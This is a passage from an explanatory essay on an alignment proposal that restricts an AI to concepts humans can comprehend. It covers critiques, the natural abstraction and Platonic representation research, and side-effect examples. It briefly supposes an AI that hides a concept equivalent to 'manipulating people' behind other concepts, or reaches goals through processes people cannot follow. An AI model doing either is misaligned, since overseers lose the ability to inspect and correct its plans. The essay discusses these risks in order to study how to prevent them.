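Q Home's alternative is to allow only programs whose inner workings resemble patterns in the sensory data. If a simple program describes dog-shaped patches of pixels, a program with a very similar structure should describe the physical objects causing those patches. The dogs should be easy to find in that second program. Q Home asked Google's AI model Gemini to search for existing work on such programs, and the only interesting lead was agent-based modelling, which simulates many objects that each follow simple rules. So this part of the measure still describes the kind of program Q Home needs but not how to get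 one.

### A language that is both safe and useful

TsviBT asked how anyone could tell that an AI was working through permitted concepts rather than forbidden ones. An AI might have no concept labelled "manipulating people" but still have another that serves the same function. TsviBT calls this the conceptual Doppelgänger problem. The problem is especially hard if the designers can't use the forbidden concepts when they write the rules.

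Q Home replied that the AI would form its concepts in a special language that lets people measure each concept's complexity. An AI that used only concepts up to a certain complexity could not carry out a task in a "weird" way, so it could not have a harmful double of a forbidden concept.

TsviBT then asked how such an AI could know things that people don't while much simpler AIs could still judge whether its plans were good. TsviBT described a language that makes an AI safe and leaves it useful as "almost just a restatement of the whole alignment problem".

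Q Home accepted that defining such a language more or less restates the problem, but said the post also gives the language's main principle and reasons to think it would work. Suppose a simple AI wants to protect a diamond and treats it as a basic object, while the next, cleverer AI sees only clouds of atoms. If the ranking lets us match the diamond with a particular cloud, we can tell which of the cleverer AI's plans would preserve the diamond. We could also tell whether a strange treatment of the diamond is necessary, though Q Home admitted checking this is probably hard and might need another insight.

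This reply describes what the language would achieve if the matching worked. TsviBT had asked how to make the matching work when the cleverer AI has ideas that people lack, and Q Home relies on the restriction claim to answer that. If people care only about things whose behaviour is simple, the matching only has to find simple things. Someone who doubts the restriction claim will therefore doubt that the language is enough.

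Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which form their own internal representations in training, without being given a language with a built-in scale of difficulty. Q Home assumes that the AI is not "just a trained neural network" and told another commenter, "I don't know how to apply my idea directly to neural networks." Another reader, plex, liked the idea but thought the restriction would probably limit an AI's power a lot.

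The whole proposal is informal, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published a formal version or tested one.

### Whether different minds share concepts

Work on a rival idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis, has gone further. The hypothesis is that many kinds of mind will arrive at the same concepts. Q Home's proposal doesn't need this to be true.

Gas shows why very different minds might summarise the world in the same way. Every time two molecules collide, any uncertainty about their speeds grows, so even a superintelligence soon loses track of them. After a short time, almost the only useful facts about gas in a closed box are its energy, its volume and the number of molecules. Humans and aliens should therefore both use these facts to summarise it.

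The translation theorem by Wentworth and Lorell also covers cases where its conditions hold only approximately. Suppose Carol tosses a biased coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does it again. The two results will nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair. On average, someone who knows all the tosses in one batch has only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other batch's result, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's result. But often no variable meets the conditions even approximately, and then the theorem does not apply.

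At the end of 2025, *The Plan 2025 Update* (Wentworth, 2025) described the search for the next step as "wide open". Researchers could study physical systems to see which summaries suit them, as with gas, or look inside neural networks to see how the networks represent such systems. Wentworth understood the second approach less well. One commenter objected that concepts like love and humour depend on the kind of mind that has them, so they may come naturally to humans but not to AIs. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the field has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

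There is more evidence on a related idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and others proposed in 2024. It holds that as neural networks become more capable, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common measures of similarity give larger networks higher scores even when the networks have nothing in common. This is partly because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, and larger networks provide more chances for a high score by coincidence.

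To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that, for example, pictures no longer went with their own captions, and measured how much similarity remained by chance. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but each item's nearest neighbours still overlapped across networks significantly more than chance would predict. If there are 1,001 items and we compare the ten nearest neighbours of each, two unrelated networks should have only 10/1,000, or 1%, of those neighbours in common.

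In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) thought this result understated the agreement. For each network, they found the shortest set of links joining all the items, then counted the links that each pair of networks shared. More capable networks generally shared more links, so the agreement covered relations across the whole collection and not just among neighbours. When the researchers also required the lengths of the links to match, the agreement was much weaker and increased less with capability.

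Two networks can both represent a diamond as more like a ruby than like a dog, and still differ on how much a diamond can change before it stops being one. This difference matters if an AI has to protect diamonds. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) gives the example of image classifiers, which may label ordinary pictures of apples as a person would, yet label an apple as a toaster after a change the person barely notices. Researchers trained other networks to give consistent answers for the same picture at several resolutions. To fool these networks, they had to make changes that people could recognise, such as colouring an elephant green and adding spikes to turn it into a dinosaur. So whether a network shares our concepts may depend on how people build it, and concepts that match in ordinary cases may stop matching when an AI optimises hard for them.

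Other critics hold views closer to Q Home's. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, argue that a creature's representations depend on what it can sense, understand and act on. Bees see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't see, and a bee with a bigger brain still wouldn't see the world as a person does. On this view, minds share concepts only where their needs and abilities overlap. Q Home likewise suggests that if we gave an AI a mechanical hand, "objects that are easy to manipulate with the hand" should become a natural concept for it. Q Home also suggests that an AI that understood the world through its simplest actions would have more in common with us.

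A comment under *A Test Suite for Concepts* gives a case where this approach might work better than looking for natural concepts. Stools, rocking chairs and aeroplane seats have little in common physically, so "chair" may not be natural in the way the temperature of a gas is. But one person can sit on any of them, so an AI that sorted objects by what people can do with them would group them together.

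*An Ontology of Representations Limits of Universality* argues that current AI systems converge on the human-scale world, as human instruments and theories present it, rather than on an objective picture of reality. If this is right, it counts against the stronger forms of the natural abstraction hypothesis, but it may be enough for Q Home, whose ranking is about what humans can follow.

### Which parts need the restriction claim

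Even if the restriction claim is false, it may be a good idea to stop an AI from reaching its goals through processes that people can't follow. Whatever people care about, they have a reason to prefer a coat of pink paint to a plan that steers billions of water droplets, because they can inspect only the paint. The design of the robot that stops when its work no longer affects its score doesn't depend on the claim either. An AI that truthfully told a simpler AI where a diamond was would be useful even to people who also cared about things they couldn't comprehend.

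But every action also has countless effects that nobody intends. Painting a car shifts a vast number of atoms, and an AI that had to account for all of them could never paint anything. Q Home's proposal lets the AI ignore these effects as long as they don't build up into something people can comprehend. The restriction claim justifies this, because if people care only about comprehensible things, nothing they care about has changed.

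Suppose an AI has to shrink an archive of recorded music. It keeps the length, volume and speed of every recording the same and discards tiny details of the sound. A side-effect score based on those properties would stay low, but listeners may find that the performances no longer move them. Q Home accepts that the beauty of a song depends on brain processes that a few simple properties can't capture, so a low score wouldn't show that the archive was safe. The AI could play samples to listeners before deleting the originals, but then it would be relying on their judgement instead of the score.

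The ranking could also fail people who care about a particular object itself, and not only about the features they can understand. An AI using it might find the right diamond but have no reason to reject an excellent copy. This wouldn't matter to a factory that needs diamonds for its drills, but a widow's family would have to tell the AI that no other stone can replace the one in her ring.
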